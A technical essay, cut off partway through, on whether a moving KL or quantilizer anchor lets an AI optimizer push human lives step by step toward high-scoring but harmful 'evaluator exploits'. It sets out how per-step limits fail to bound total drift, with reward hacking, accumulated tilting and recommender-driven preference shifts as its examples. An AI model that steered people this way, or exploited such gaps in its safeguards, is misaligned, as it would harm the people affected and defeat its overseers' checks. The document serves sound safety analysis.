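# Moving reference distributions and incremental drift toward evaluator exploits

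## The proposal, the worry and the terms

A moving reference distribution is a proposed safeguard for AI systems that try to improve human lives. In such a system, the *evaluator* is a learned model that takes a description of how people live and scores how well their lives are going. The *optimizer* is the AI system that acts on the world to raise that score, for example by running a health service or recommending what people watch. The safeguard penalizes or forbids large departures from an *anchor*, a statistical picture of how people actually live, and re-estimates the anchor from time to time so that people remain free to change. The worry is that the optimizer could shift how people live a little in each period, and the anchor would then shift to match. Over a long run, these small, permitted changes might lead people into the kind of life the anchor was meant to rule out.

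An anchor is useful because a learned score is trustworthy only near the data behind it. An evaluator learns from ordinary lives, in which people who report being content are mostly doing well. That data doesn't determine what score to give a life in which the contentment comes from a sedative. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general failure, in which a learned relationship between a measure and a goal holds roughly where it was observed, and selecting for high values of the measure pushes toward places where the relationship no longer holds. In one of the paper's examples, curve fitting, a simple polynomial fits well where the higher-order terms are small, but searching for its highest values tends to lead to regions where those terms are large.

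An *evaluator exploit* is a way of living that the evaluator scores highly although it is bad for the people who live it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to get AI systems to reveal what they know, describes a similar problem. A planner that searches for futures that look good on camera may choose one in which the cameras have been tampered with to show happy people regardless of what is happening. Evaluator exploits can occur even when the sensors accurately show how people live, because the error is in the judgment of whether that life is good for them.

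### Distance from ordinary life

A toy population helps illustrate the definitions. In it, 99 percent of people live ordinary lives. The other 1 percent spend nearly all their waking hours with an AI companion that keeps them cheerful, and have given up their other relationships. Suppose that the evaluator scores companion living one point higher than ordinary living, but that companion living is actually worse and so counts as an exploit by stipulation.

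*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a new distribution of lives $P$ and an anchor $Q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

To calculate the divergence, one draws a life from the new distribution, takes the logarithm of how many times more common that kind of life is than it was under the anchor, and averages over many draws. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If nothing changes, the divergence is zero. If companion living grows from 1 percent to 10 percent, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14 nats. If it grows to 50 percent, the divergence is about 1.6 nats. If anyone takes up a way of living that has no share in the anchor, the divergence is infinite, which causes problems discussed below.

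A *KL penalty* subtracts a multiple of this distance from the score, so that the optimizer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[s(x)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q),$$

where $s$ is the evaluator's score and $\beta$ sets how much departure costs. The device comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model against a learned score of its answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason for it: a model that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit the score's errors. The reference in that setting is usually the language model as it stood before this stage of training, and Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, already call it the anchor.

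The distribution that does best under a KL penalty has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses to explain how such systems go wrong:

$$P^*(x) \propto Q(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

This reweighting, which makes higher-scoring outcomes exponentially more likely, is called *tilting*. In the toy population, the one-point advantage multiplies the odds of companion living by $e^{1/\beta}$. Its share rises from 1 percent to 2.7 percent with $\beta = 1$, to 36 percent with $\beta = 0.25$, and to more than 99 percent with $\beta = 0.1$. The formula doesn't account for whether companion living is good for anyone, so the penalty only slows the move toward an exploit, by an amount that depends on $\beta$. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing $\beta$: staying close to a mediocre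 reference limits how good the result can be, while moving further away lets errors in the score affect the result again.

A *trust region* is the set of distributions within a fixed distance of the anchor. It replaces the penalty on distance with a limit, and the optimizer may choose freely among only the distributions in this set. The name is familiar from trust region policy optimization, a training method that keeps each new version of a system close to the last. With a limit of 0.15 nats, the toy optimizer may raise companion living from 1 percent to 10 percent but not to 50 percent, however large the gain in score.

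### What a fixed anchor buys

A *fixed anchor* is one that its designers estimate once and never update. Jessica Taylor's proposal for a *quantilizer* (2016) gives the clearest account of why a fixed anchor is useful. Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, offered it as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks at random from those, in proportion to their original weights.

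The guarantee takes two lines. The quantilizer throws away a share $1-q$ of the base distribution and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. Now take any cost $c$ that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Multiplying through and summing gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

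MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of the work, says that picking from the top 10 percent does at most 10 times as much expected harm as relying on the base distribution, and picking from the top 1 percent at most 100 times as much. Suppose one in 100,000 of the plans a person might come up with would end in a disaster that the score misses. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks such a plan with probability at most one in 1,000. The probability is that high only if all the disastrous plans are in the top 1 percent, but exploits would be there, since they are by definition bad options that score well. An agent that always takes the top-scoring plan has no such protection, because if that plan is disastrous, the agent picks it every time.

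The same arithmetic applies to ways of living. With $q = 0.1$ and the toy anchor, companion living can reach at most 10 percent. Because the anchor is fixed, this ceiling stays the same from the first year to the thirtieth, provided the rule applies to how people live in every year. A limit in nats is a weaker guarantee, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the multiple and does not cap the multiple. The 0.15-nat limit permits roughly tenfold growth for something that starts at 1 percent. Under the same limit, something that starts at one in a million can grow about 17,000-fold, to 1.7 percent.

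Taylor's guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection if ordinary behavior is already dangerous. It also covers only a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

### What it costs, and the proposed remedy

A fixed anchor could cause stagnation. An anchor estimated in 1900 would give zero probability to a life with antibiotics or mobile phones. Such a life would be infinitely far from the anchor under KL divergence, and a quantilizer could not choose it at any $q$, because one over $q$ times zero is still zero. A real design would smooth the distribution somehow to avoid these zeros, but it would still pull the optimizer toward the past. If the rule also penalizes the optimizer for departures from the anchor that people choose for themselves, the optimizer has a reason to stop people from changing. Krakovna, Orseau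 and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. Under penalties for departing from the starting state, their agent took the dish off the belt, because a person eating it is an irreversible change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, considered holding users to their initial preferences and called that proposal very crude, because people routinely change what they want.

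The remedy is a *moving anchor*, which the designers re-estimate from how people live now, together with a *step limit*, a bound on how far the distribution of lives may move between two updates. An *acceptance test* is any rule that decides whether a single step may go ahead. Let $Q_t$ be the anchor after update $t$ and $P$ the distribution of lives that a proposed step would bring about. The simplest acceptance test permits the step when $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_t) \le \varepsilon$. A *total limit* would instead bound the distance from a fixed starting point $Q_0$ over all steps together, which would bring back some of the stagnation.

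Moving references are already common in the training of language models. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) tests two kinds, one that blends a little of the current model into the reference at every step and one that replaces the reference at intervals. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a method called ProRL moves its reference because training with a fixed one stalls after a few hundred steps, as the accumulated penalty overwhelms the score. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved for a simplified class of models that resetting the reference to the latest version of the model lets training reach the best achievable score through a series of strictly local improvements, whereas tying the model strongly to the original reference would leave it far short of that score.

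That result is good news if the score is the goal, which is what Huang and colleagues assume. An evaluator of human wellbeing is a stand-in for the goal, and its highest scores may belong to exploits. There is a second difference. In language-model training the thing that moves is a model, and engineers copy it into the reference on purpose. Here the thing that moves is how people live, and the update takes in whatever it finds. Krakovna and colleagues describe a miniature of the problem. They consider a baseline that restarts from the previous moment, so that the agent answers only for its latest action. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt then looks harmless, since the vase is still whole, and by the time it falls and breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. (Their fix is to compare projected futures as well as present states.)

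### The argument against letting it move

The case against the moving anchor has six premises.

1. The anchor follows present lives. Each update takes in how people live at the time, whatever led them to live that way.
2. The optimizer changes present lives. It could hardly raise the score otherwise.
3. A step limit does not bound the total. Each update sets the measured distance back to zero, so a rule about distance since the last update puts no ceiling on distance since the start.
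4. Some series of steps, each of which passes the acceptance test, leads from present lives to an evaluator exploit.
5. Something pushes the world along that series and not along one of the many harmless ones.
6. Correction comes too late. Nobody repairs the evaluator or halts the optimizer before people have settled into the exploit.

If all six hold, people end up with bad lives that receive a high score, and no step on record broke the rule.

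Two more terms distinguish the fifth premise from the first three. *Drift* is accumulated movement of the anchor, whatever its cause. Languages change and families get smaller even without an optimizer, and a moving anchor is meant to allow such changes. *Steering* is drift that occurs because it serves the optimizer's objective. The first three premises imply only that the anchor could drift without limit, in no particular direction.

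The argument draws on several literatures, most of them about something other than wellbeing scores. The work closest to the first two premises studies feedback between AI systems and their users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, reinforce those beliefs in people, and then learn from the result. They fear that such a loop makes beliefs uniform and entrenches false ones, so continual relearning from people can itself cause stagnation.

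The third premise is mathematical, and the theory of reference resets bears on it directly. The fourth draws on the study of Goodhart's law but also requires that small, acceptable steps lead to the failure. The closest parallel to the fifth is the recommender system. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement has an incentive to shift its users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. The reference they prefer also moves, but it follows an estimate of how preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence, whereas the moving anchor discussed here follows people as they are, including the system's influence on them.

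*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the fullest treatment of the sixth premise. It lists five mechanisms by which a society that hands its decisions to AI systems with easy-to-measure goals could lose the ability to turn back. Some are familiar from politics, such as competitive pressure and lobbying by those who profit. Another is honest disagreement, because for a while people really would be better off than they are today, and there would be legitimate arguments about whether anything had gone wrong.

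## Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

In the toy population, 1 percent of people start out in companion living, and a limit of 0.15 nats from a fixed anchor keeps that share to about 10 percent. If the anchor then moves to the new population, the next step can raise the share to 30 percent. Four more steps, none larger than 0.15 nats, raise it to 57, 82, 99 and 100 percent. All six steps pass the acceptance test, but a single step from the original population to the final one would have failed the same test. A tighter limit would only increase the number of steps needed.

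### What small steps are for

Trust region policy optimization is the standard example of a method that limits each step. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) used it in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* to train policies for simulated robots that swim, hop and walk, and for playing Atari games from images of the screen. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

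Their difficulty was stale data. A trainer has to judge a new policy from experience gathered under the old one, but the new policy will lead the agent into different situations, and the old experience doesn't show how often those will come up. For a small change in the policy the resulting error is negligible. For a large change it can make a harmful update look like an improvement. Schulman and colleagues proved a bound on the error:

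$$\eta(\pi') \ge L_{\pi}(\pi') - C\, D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi, \pi').$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, and $L_\pi(\pi')$ is the estimate of that total for the new policy $\pi'$ from data gathered under the old policy $\pi$. The last term is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation, times a constant $C$. When the two policies are the same, the right-hand side equals the old policy's expected reward. A trainer who picks the policy with the highest right-hand side in each round therefore never lowers the expected reward.

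With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 40,000 times the most that a single action can gain or lose relative to the policy's average, so the penalty allows only tiny steps. The practical method replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence from the previous policy, which makes the guarantee approximate.

In each round, that limit restricts only the distance from the latest policy, so nothing in the method bounds the distance from the first policy. Schulman and colleagues had no reason to want such a bound, because the limit exists to keep an estimate accurate while the data are slightly out of date, and each round brings new data. The guarantee also concerns only $\eta$, the expected value of whatever reward the designers supply. If they supply an evaluator's score, the theorem guarantees that the score never falls. Wellbeing doesn't appear in the inequality,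 so it could fall in every round without contradicting the theorem.

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, proved a more general result for a large class of training methods that includes this one. If the updates are exact, the expected reward never falls and the policy converges to one with the highest possible reward. This holds under almost any limit on the size of an update, as long as the limit always leaves some room to move in every direction. So if an exploit has the highest score, a smaller step limit makes training take longer but doesn't change where it ends up.

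Even before wellbeing is considered, the guarantee about the score is weaker in real systems than in theory. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) examined trust region policy optimization and its simpler successor, proximal policy optimization. As training went on, the quantity that the algorithms optimize at each step became a worse guide to the task's own reward, and steps that raised that quantity often lowered the reward. Kuba and colleagues add that proximal policy optimization regularly exceeds its own step limits.

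### How the tilts accumulate

For a KL penalty one can work out exactly where a moving anchor ends up. In a single round the optimizer's best choice is the tilted anchor, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof of this. With $Q_t$ as the current anchor, it rewrites the penalized score as

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[s] - \beta D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_t) = \beta \ln Z_t - \beta D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*), \qquad P^*(x) = \frac{Q_t(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}}{Z_t},$$

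where $Z_t$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $P$. The second is zero if $P$ equals $P^*$ and negative otherwise, so $P^*$ is the only maximizer.

Now let the anchor move. The designers re-estimate it from how people live, which is $P^*$, and the next round tilts the result again. After two rounds the original anchor carries the factor $e^{s/\beta}$ twice, and after $K$ rounds it carries it $K$ times:

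$$Q_K(x) \propto Q_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,s(x)}{\beta}\right) = Q_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s(x)}{\beta/K}\right).$$

The last expression is the solution of a single round with a fixed anchor and a penalty of $\beta/K$. Fifty rounds therefore take an optimizer to the same distribution as one round with the penalty divided by 50. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) and *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both derive this equivalence. Zhu and colleagues call the effect *accumulated tilting* and point out that the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring outcomes as $K$ grows. The designers' choice of $\beta$ affects only how quickly this happens.

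### A worked example

Suppose a single number $x$ describes how someone lives, for instance how much entertainment they get, measured in standard deviations above today's average. Today, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's score is $x$. True wellbeing is $x - x^2/10$, which stays close to the score for ordinary lives, peaks at $x = 5$ and returns to zero at $x = 10$. Let $\beta$ be 5.

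Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 by $e^{x/5}$ raises its mean by 0.2 and doesn't change its standard deviation. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the square of the difference between their means, so the KL divergence of each step is $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$ nats. If the mean is $m$, average wellbeing is $m - (m^2+1)/10$.

| Rounds | Mean score | Mean wellbeing | Sum of step costs (nats) | Distance from the start (nats) |
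| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 10 | −0.1 | 1 | 50 |
| 75 | 15 | −7.6 | 1.5 | 112.5 |

After 50 rounds people are no better off than when they started, and from then on they are worse off. The sum of the step divergences understates the total divergence from the start. Fifty gaps of 0.2 add up to a gap of 10, and because divergence depends on the square of the gap, the total divergence grows with $K^2$ while the sum grows only with $K$. A regulator who added up the divergences of all 50 steps would get 1 nat, when the true divergence from the start is 50 nats.

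That sum has a ceiling, but it doesn't help because it rises with the score, and the score can keep rising for as long as people move toward the exploit. The optimizer can always stay where it is and incur no penalty, so its total penalty never exceeds its total gain in score. Kuba and colleagues prove a general version of this for their class of methods. In the example, the penalties total 5 points by round 50 (1 nat times $\beta$), and the score has risen by 10 points.

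The record of the rounds does not show when they start to lower wellbeing. In every round, the score rises by 0.2 and the distribution moves 0.02 nats from its current reference. But the first round raises mean wellbeing by about 0.2, and the fiftieth lowers it by the same amount.

The example also contains the best argument for moving the anchor. With a fixed anchor and the same $\beta$, the optimizer stops after the first step, at a mean of 0.2 and a mean wellbeing of about 0.1. With the moving anchor, people are better off than that in every round from the second to the forty-eighth. Someone who compared the two designs after ten or thirty years of yearly updates would reasonably prefer the moving one.

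### Repeated quantilization

The cap that Taylor's quantilizer puts on each option compounds in the same way. If each round's output becomes the base for the next, then after $K$ rounds an option may be up to $(1/q)^K$ times as likely as it was at the start.

With $q = 1/2$, each round discards the lower-scoring half of the options, which can at most double the probability of any outcome. Twenty rounds can multiply that probability by up to $2^{20}$, or about one million. If the ranking of the options stays the same, those 20 rounds have the same effect as a single round that keeps the top millionth, because the top half of the top half is the top quarter, and so on. In the earlier case, one plan in 100,000 ends in a disaster that the score misses. One round keeps the risk to at most one in 50,000, but after 17 rounds the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer limits the risk.

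In the normal example, 20 such rounds leave only lives above 4.8, which happens to be close to the best point. After 77 rounds, every remaining life is above 10 and so worse than the average life at the start. The KL divergences of the steps add up exactly here, at 0.69 nats a round, so measuring each step from a new reference causes the problem with step limits even without the squares in the KL divergence between normal distributions.

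Repeated selection of this kind is an established search algorithm called the cross-entropy method. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* describes its basic scheme as repeatedly scoring a sample of solutions and refocusing the distribution on a top percentage of them. The paper's own finding is that with noisy scores the method optimizes a quantile of the score rather than its average. Designers who keep refreshing a quantilizer's base distribution have therefore built an optimizer, even though Taylor meant quantilizers as an alternative to optimizers.

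### What the derivation takes for granted

The formula assumes that the evaluator stays the same in every round. If the designers retrain it, the exponent becomes the sum of the successive scores divided by $\beta$. Errors that all the versions share still accumulate, but errors that differ between versions partly cancel. That may be why *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found less over-optimization in later rounds when developers retrained the reward model each time.

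It also assumes that the optimizer finds the exact maximum, but the drift continues, more slowly, if the optimizer falls slightly short. By the proof above, an optimizer's shortfall on the penalized score equals $\beta$ times its distance from the tilted distribution. With $\beta = 5$, anything within 0.01 points of the maximum is within 0.002 nats of the tilt. In the worked example, an optimizer that always erred on the low side by 0.002 nats would move the mean by about 0.14 a round and would need 73 rounds to do what the exact optimizer does in 50.

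The most important assumption is that no outcome was impossible at the start. Under a KL penalty, the optimizer can't give any probability to something that the reference rules out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes this for language models. The worked example relies on a normal distribution, which gives every value of $x$ some probability, however small. But eight billion actual people drawn from it would include nobody much above 6.4. If the optimizer could only make existing ways of living more common, the population would stall near 6.4, with a mean wellbeing of about 2.3, and never reach 10.

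That isn't a safeguard, though, because people vary what they copy from one another. Each update of the anchor can include a few lives slightly beyond the old edge, and the next round can tilt toward those. Designers who fit a smooth curve to the data would also add the missing tail. The protection gained from the assumption's failure therefore depends on how fast people come up with new ways of living at the high-scoring end.

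### Accumulated tilting in an image generator

Zhu and colleagues wanted to explain a failure visible in generated images. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, on several rewards, including how accurately software could read the text requested in the prompt. They judged the images by measures not used in training, among them ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences. Before training, the generator scored 0.59 for text accuracy and 0.87 on ImageReward.

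Two earlier methods with a moving reference, DiffusionNFT and Advantage Weighted Matching, both raised text accuracy to 0.97, but ImageReward fell to −0.81 and −0.64 respectively. Zhu and colleagues took both results from early in training, before the damage was at its worst. Their method, which adds a penalty for moving away from the initial model, reached a text accuracy of 0.92 and kept ImageReward at 0.87.

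These methods differ in more than their references, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But a moving reference evidently doesn't ruin every run of this length. Advantage Weighted Matching scored 0.96 on both measures when it used guidance, a technique that makes images follow their prompts more closely, although its images came out over-saturated.

A cleaner test within Zhu and colleagues' own method changed only how quickly the reference followed the model. With a fast-moving reference, the reward rose sooner, but the divergence from the original generator became large and unstable, and the pictures collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds. These pictures still scored well with the text-reading software, but they no longer showed the scene the prompt described.

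The slower reference was an *exponential moving average*, which shifts only part of the way toward the current model at each update. Zhu and colleagues remark that the formula for accumulated tilting is no longer exact here, but that averaging mainly slows the tilt's growth. In the worked example, if each update moves the anchor's mean a tenth of the way toward present lives, the anchor advances by 0.02 a round instead of 0.2, and the population takes about 490 rounds to reach a mean of 10.

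The penalty for moving away from the initial model, not the limit on each step, changes where training ends up. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a larger penalty slowed training and generally gave better-looking images. They recovered some of the speed by making the penalty weak for low-scoring images and strong for high-scoring ones, where a generator is more likely to be exploiting the reward. Adding this penalty to DiffusionNFT produced fewer blank white backgrounds while the reward stayed high.

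In the worked example, a second penalty of $\gamma$ times the divergence from the original distribution helps because it stops the mean at $1/\gamma$, whatever the value of $\beta$. With $\gamma = 0.2$ the mean stops at 5, where wellbeing is highest, but with $\gamma = 0.1$ it continues to 10. To choose $\gamma$, the designers therefore need to know roughly where raising the score stops improving wellbeing, which they did not know in the first place.

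### Refreshed references in language models

Results from language models are more favorable to moving references. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to reach their answers in fewer words, gives the usual argument for periodic refreshes, which is that the reference "follows progress without allowing a single large drift". This is accurate, but it leaves open how large the total drift can become after many small ones.

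Ackermann and colleagues ran the most informative test, because they had a stand-in for the truth. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts against a learned reward model, then scored the summaries with a separate "gold" reward model, which had also labeled the learned model's training data. The learned model corresponds to the evaluator here, and the gold model to true wellbeing. By the gold model's scores, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the comparison summaries 62 percent of the time with a fixed reference and 78 percent of the time with a reference refreshed every 200 training steps. Two of the other three models gained 8 and 16 points from refreshing the reference, and the third lost half a point.

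They also checked the formula, by which five rounds with $\beta = 0.3$ should give the same result as a fixed reference with $\beta = 0.06$. The learned reward came out about the same, but the gold reward, which the learned reward is meant to approximate, was much higher with the refreshed reference.

Ackermann and colleagues think this happens because a long round against one reference lets training settle in a flat region, where small changes to the model hardly affect the score, and the learned reward tends to be more accurate in such regions. The tilting formula can't capture this because it describes only where each round ends, not how training gets there. It is hard to say whether anything similar would happen with human lives. The researchers caution that favoring flat regions could backfire if the reward model is wrong in one of them. On a second task, general instruction following,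 refreshing the reference did slightly better than an ordinary penalty for one model size and worse for two.

The number of rounds matters more here. A run of 1,500 steps with a refresh every 200 steps has room for seven rounds. Seven rounds also help in the worked example, where they raise mean wellbeing from −0.1 to 1.1. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) says that one form of training with refreshed references is much less likely to end in reward hacking than continuous training because it has few rounds, usually fewer than ten. An anchor on human life might go through many more updates.

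Refreshing the reference has also done no harm where the score is rarely wrong. When a high score means a correct answer, a model can move far toward high scores without getting worse. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaced a fixed reference with a slowly averaged one and trained models on problems with known answers. Accuracy rose from 50.8 to 53.9 percent on a set of olympiad problems, and average accuracy rose from 31.2 to 34.8 percent on seven sets of questions that call for a search engine.

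Drift is still a concern when the feedback contains mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, argues that errors learned from noisy preferences in one round enter the next round's reference, and that later rounds can then amplify them. However, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found no consistent evidence of reward hacking in its experiments with iterated training, though updating only the reference worked less well than also improving the training data.

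In all of these experiments, the new reference comes entirely from the model being trained. An anchor estimated from human lives would also include people the optimizer has barely influenced, and the tilting formula has no term for them.

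## How people outside the optimizer's influence hold the anchor back

Some people never use the optimizer's services, or use them and ignore the advice. Their lives still count toward the anchor and hold it back. The strength of this effect depends on how long old lives stay on record, how many people the optimizer reaches, and, most of all, whether everyone else keeps living the same way when their neighbors change.

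### How long the anchor remembers

Suppose again that a single number describes how someone lives. The anchor is now the average of that number over $n$ recorded lives, and it starts at zero. Each new entry is tested separately and counts only if it lies within one unit of the current average. An optimizer pushing the average upward then does best by placing each person it influences exactly one unit above the current average.

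If the record keeps every past life, each new entry has to share the average with more and more old ones. The $k$-th influenced entry moves the average by $1/(n+k)$, so after $i$ such entries the displacement is

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

With a fixed window of $n$ entries, each new life replaces an old one. If the designers discard an old entry at random, its expected value is the current average. Each influenced entry therefore raises the average by $1/n in expectation, and $i$ of them raise it by $i/n$. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved both results for software that flags data points far from a running average, along with the result for partial influence below.

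With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the average three units takes about 19,000 influenced entries under full memory and 3,000 with the window. In the earlier worked example, people were no better off than at the start once the mean had moved ten standard deviations. If one unit is one standard deviation, that takes about 22 million entries under full memory and 10,000 with the window. Neither rule limits how far the average can move, because even the logarithmic growth under full memory has no upper bound.

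The window is weaker still if the designers always discard the oldest entry, which seems the natural choice for representing present life. This removes the entries that are furthest behind. In a steady drift, the lives in the window were added $n/2$ entries ago on average, and each was one unit ahead of the window's average when it was added. The average therefore advances one unit every $n/2$ entries, twice as fast as under random replacement. Starting from an uninfluenced record of 1,000, the three-unit move takes about 1,700 new entries.

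Long memory slows the anchor's adjustment to welcome change in the same way. Suppose a cheap treatment for back pain permanently moves everyone up by one unit. A window that discards the oldest entries catches up completely after 1,000 new lives. Under full memory, the anchor needs 9,000 new lives to cover nine tenths of the distance, or 900,000 if the record already holds 100,000. Kloft and Laskov also object that full memory hinders adjustment to legitimate change. If the treatment moved people two units at once, the test would reject their lives and the anchor would never follow, however short its memory.

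### How many people the optimizer influences

Now suppose that the optimizer influences only a share $v$ of the people who enter the record, and that everyone else's life stays centered on the old average of zero. With random replacement, the expected displacement after one more entry is

$$D' = D + \frac{1}{n}\bigl[\,v - (1-v)\,D\,\bigr].$$

An influenced entry pulls the average up by one unit, divided by $n$. An uninfluenced entry pulls it back by the whole distance it has traveled so far, again divided by $n$. The backward pull therefore strengthens as the average moves, until the two cancel at

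$$D = \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

The expected average never exceeds this ceiling, which is about 0.05 units when $v$ is 0.05, one unit when $v$ is 0.5, and nine units when $v$ is 0.9. To move the average three units, the optimizer has to influence at least three quarters of the population, no matter how many rounds it has. The ceiling doesn't depend on memory length. With full memory, the average approaches the same ceiling more slowly.

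This is the first real limit on total drift in the argument so far. The rules don't need to set a fixed starting point, because people outside the optimizer's influence provide one.

The ceiling applies to the average, however, and the people the optimizer influences are one unit beyond the average, so at the ceiling they are at $1/(1-v)$. If the optimizer influences half the population ($v = 0.5$), that half ends up at two and the other half stays at zero, which puts the average at one. If it influences 90 percent, those people end up at ten, the level at which wellbeing in the earlier example has fallen back to zero. If it influences 5 percent, they end up at about 1.05, because the uninfluenced majority keeps the average close to where it was, which protects the minority. For a national health service, or a feed that most people read every day, $v$ could be close to one unless the designers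 deliberately keep some people outside the system's reach.

The ceiling also depends on uninfluenced lives continuing to count after the average has moved away from them. The acceptance test can prevent this. Suppose every uninfluenced person lives at exactly zero. Once the average passes one, their lives are more than one unit away, so the test rejects them as outliers and the record takes in only influenced lives. The average then climbs at full speed without limit. This happens whenever $v$ is above one half, so in this simple case the formula's ceiling of nine for $v = 0.9$ is wrong. If uninfluenced lives vary around zero, the test rejects some of them earlier, and the ceiling can fail at a smaller $v$.

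Kloft and Laskov handle this by stopping the updates and returning to a safe earlier state when more than a share $\alpha$ of ordinary entries fail the test. The ceiling then becomes

$$\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)},$$

which for $v = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ is 0.063, barely above the original 0.053. But the designers have to notice the rejected lives in order to count them. A survey that reaches people through a phone app would lose those who live without phones before any test could reject them.

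### When the other people follow

People copy one another, so the uninfluenced may not stay at zero. An early mathematical model of this comes from the social psychologist John French, who published it in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot later generalized it. In the DeGroot model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the current opinions of the people they listen to, themselves included:

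$$x_i(k+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k), \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $k$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$. Applying the model to ways of living is an extension, discussed below.

When people update their opinions by averaging, the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls, as Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*. Copying alone therefore can't move a population outside the range of opinions it already holds. But if one person never changes their mind, and everyone else listens to that person directly or through others, in an ordinary network the whole group ends up agreeing with them. Giving that person little weight only makes this take longer, but a second immovable person with a different opinion prevents it. In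 one of the tutorial's examples, someone who listens equally to themselves and to two immovable people ends up halfway between the two.

An immovable person at least stays in one place. The optimizer's most advanced users do not, because the one-unit limit moves up whenever the average does. Suppose that everyone gives a weight of 0.05 to a source that always stands one unit ahead of the population's average $m$, and the remaining 0.95 to the average itself. Then

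$$m' = 0.95\,m + 0.05\,(m+1) = m + 0.05.$$

The average rises by 0.05 a round and never stops. It passes three units after 60 rounds.

The source in this equation can be a broadcast that weakly influences everyone, or it can be 5 percent of the population, whom the optimizer influences directly while the other 95 percent copy the average. The ceiling was 0.053 units when those 95 percent stayed put, but there is no ceiling when they copy. The ceiling therefore depends on how many people would stay where they are even as everyone around them moved, which could be far fewer than the number who never deal with the optimizer.

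### Attachment to a starting point

Most people are partly swayed by others and partly hold to their own opinions. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, built a model in which the conditions that formed people's first opinions keep acting on them while they listen to others. The models of French and DeGroot are limiting cases of it. In the version most often used today, a person gives some weight $a$, called their attachment, to their initial opinion and the rest to what they hear from others.

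Let everyone start at zero with the same attachment, and let the source have weight $s$ and stand one unit ahead as before. The average now follows

$$m' = (1-a)(m+s),$$

and it settles where $m' = m$, at $s(1-a)/a$. With $s = 0.05$ this gives:

| Attachment | Average after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Stops at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | never |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 1.96 | 4.95 |
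| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

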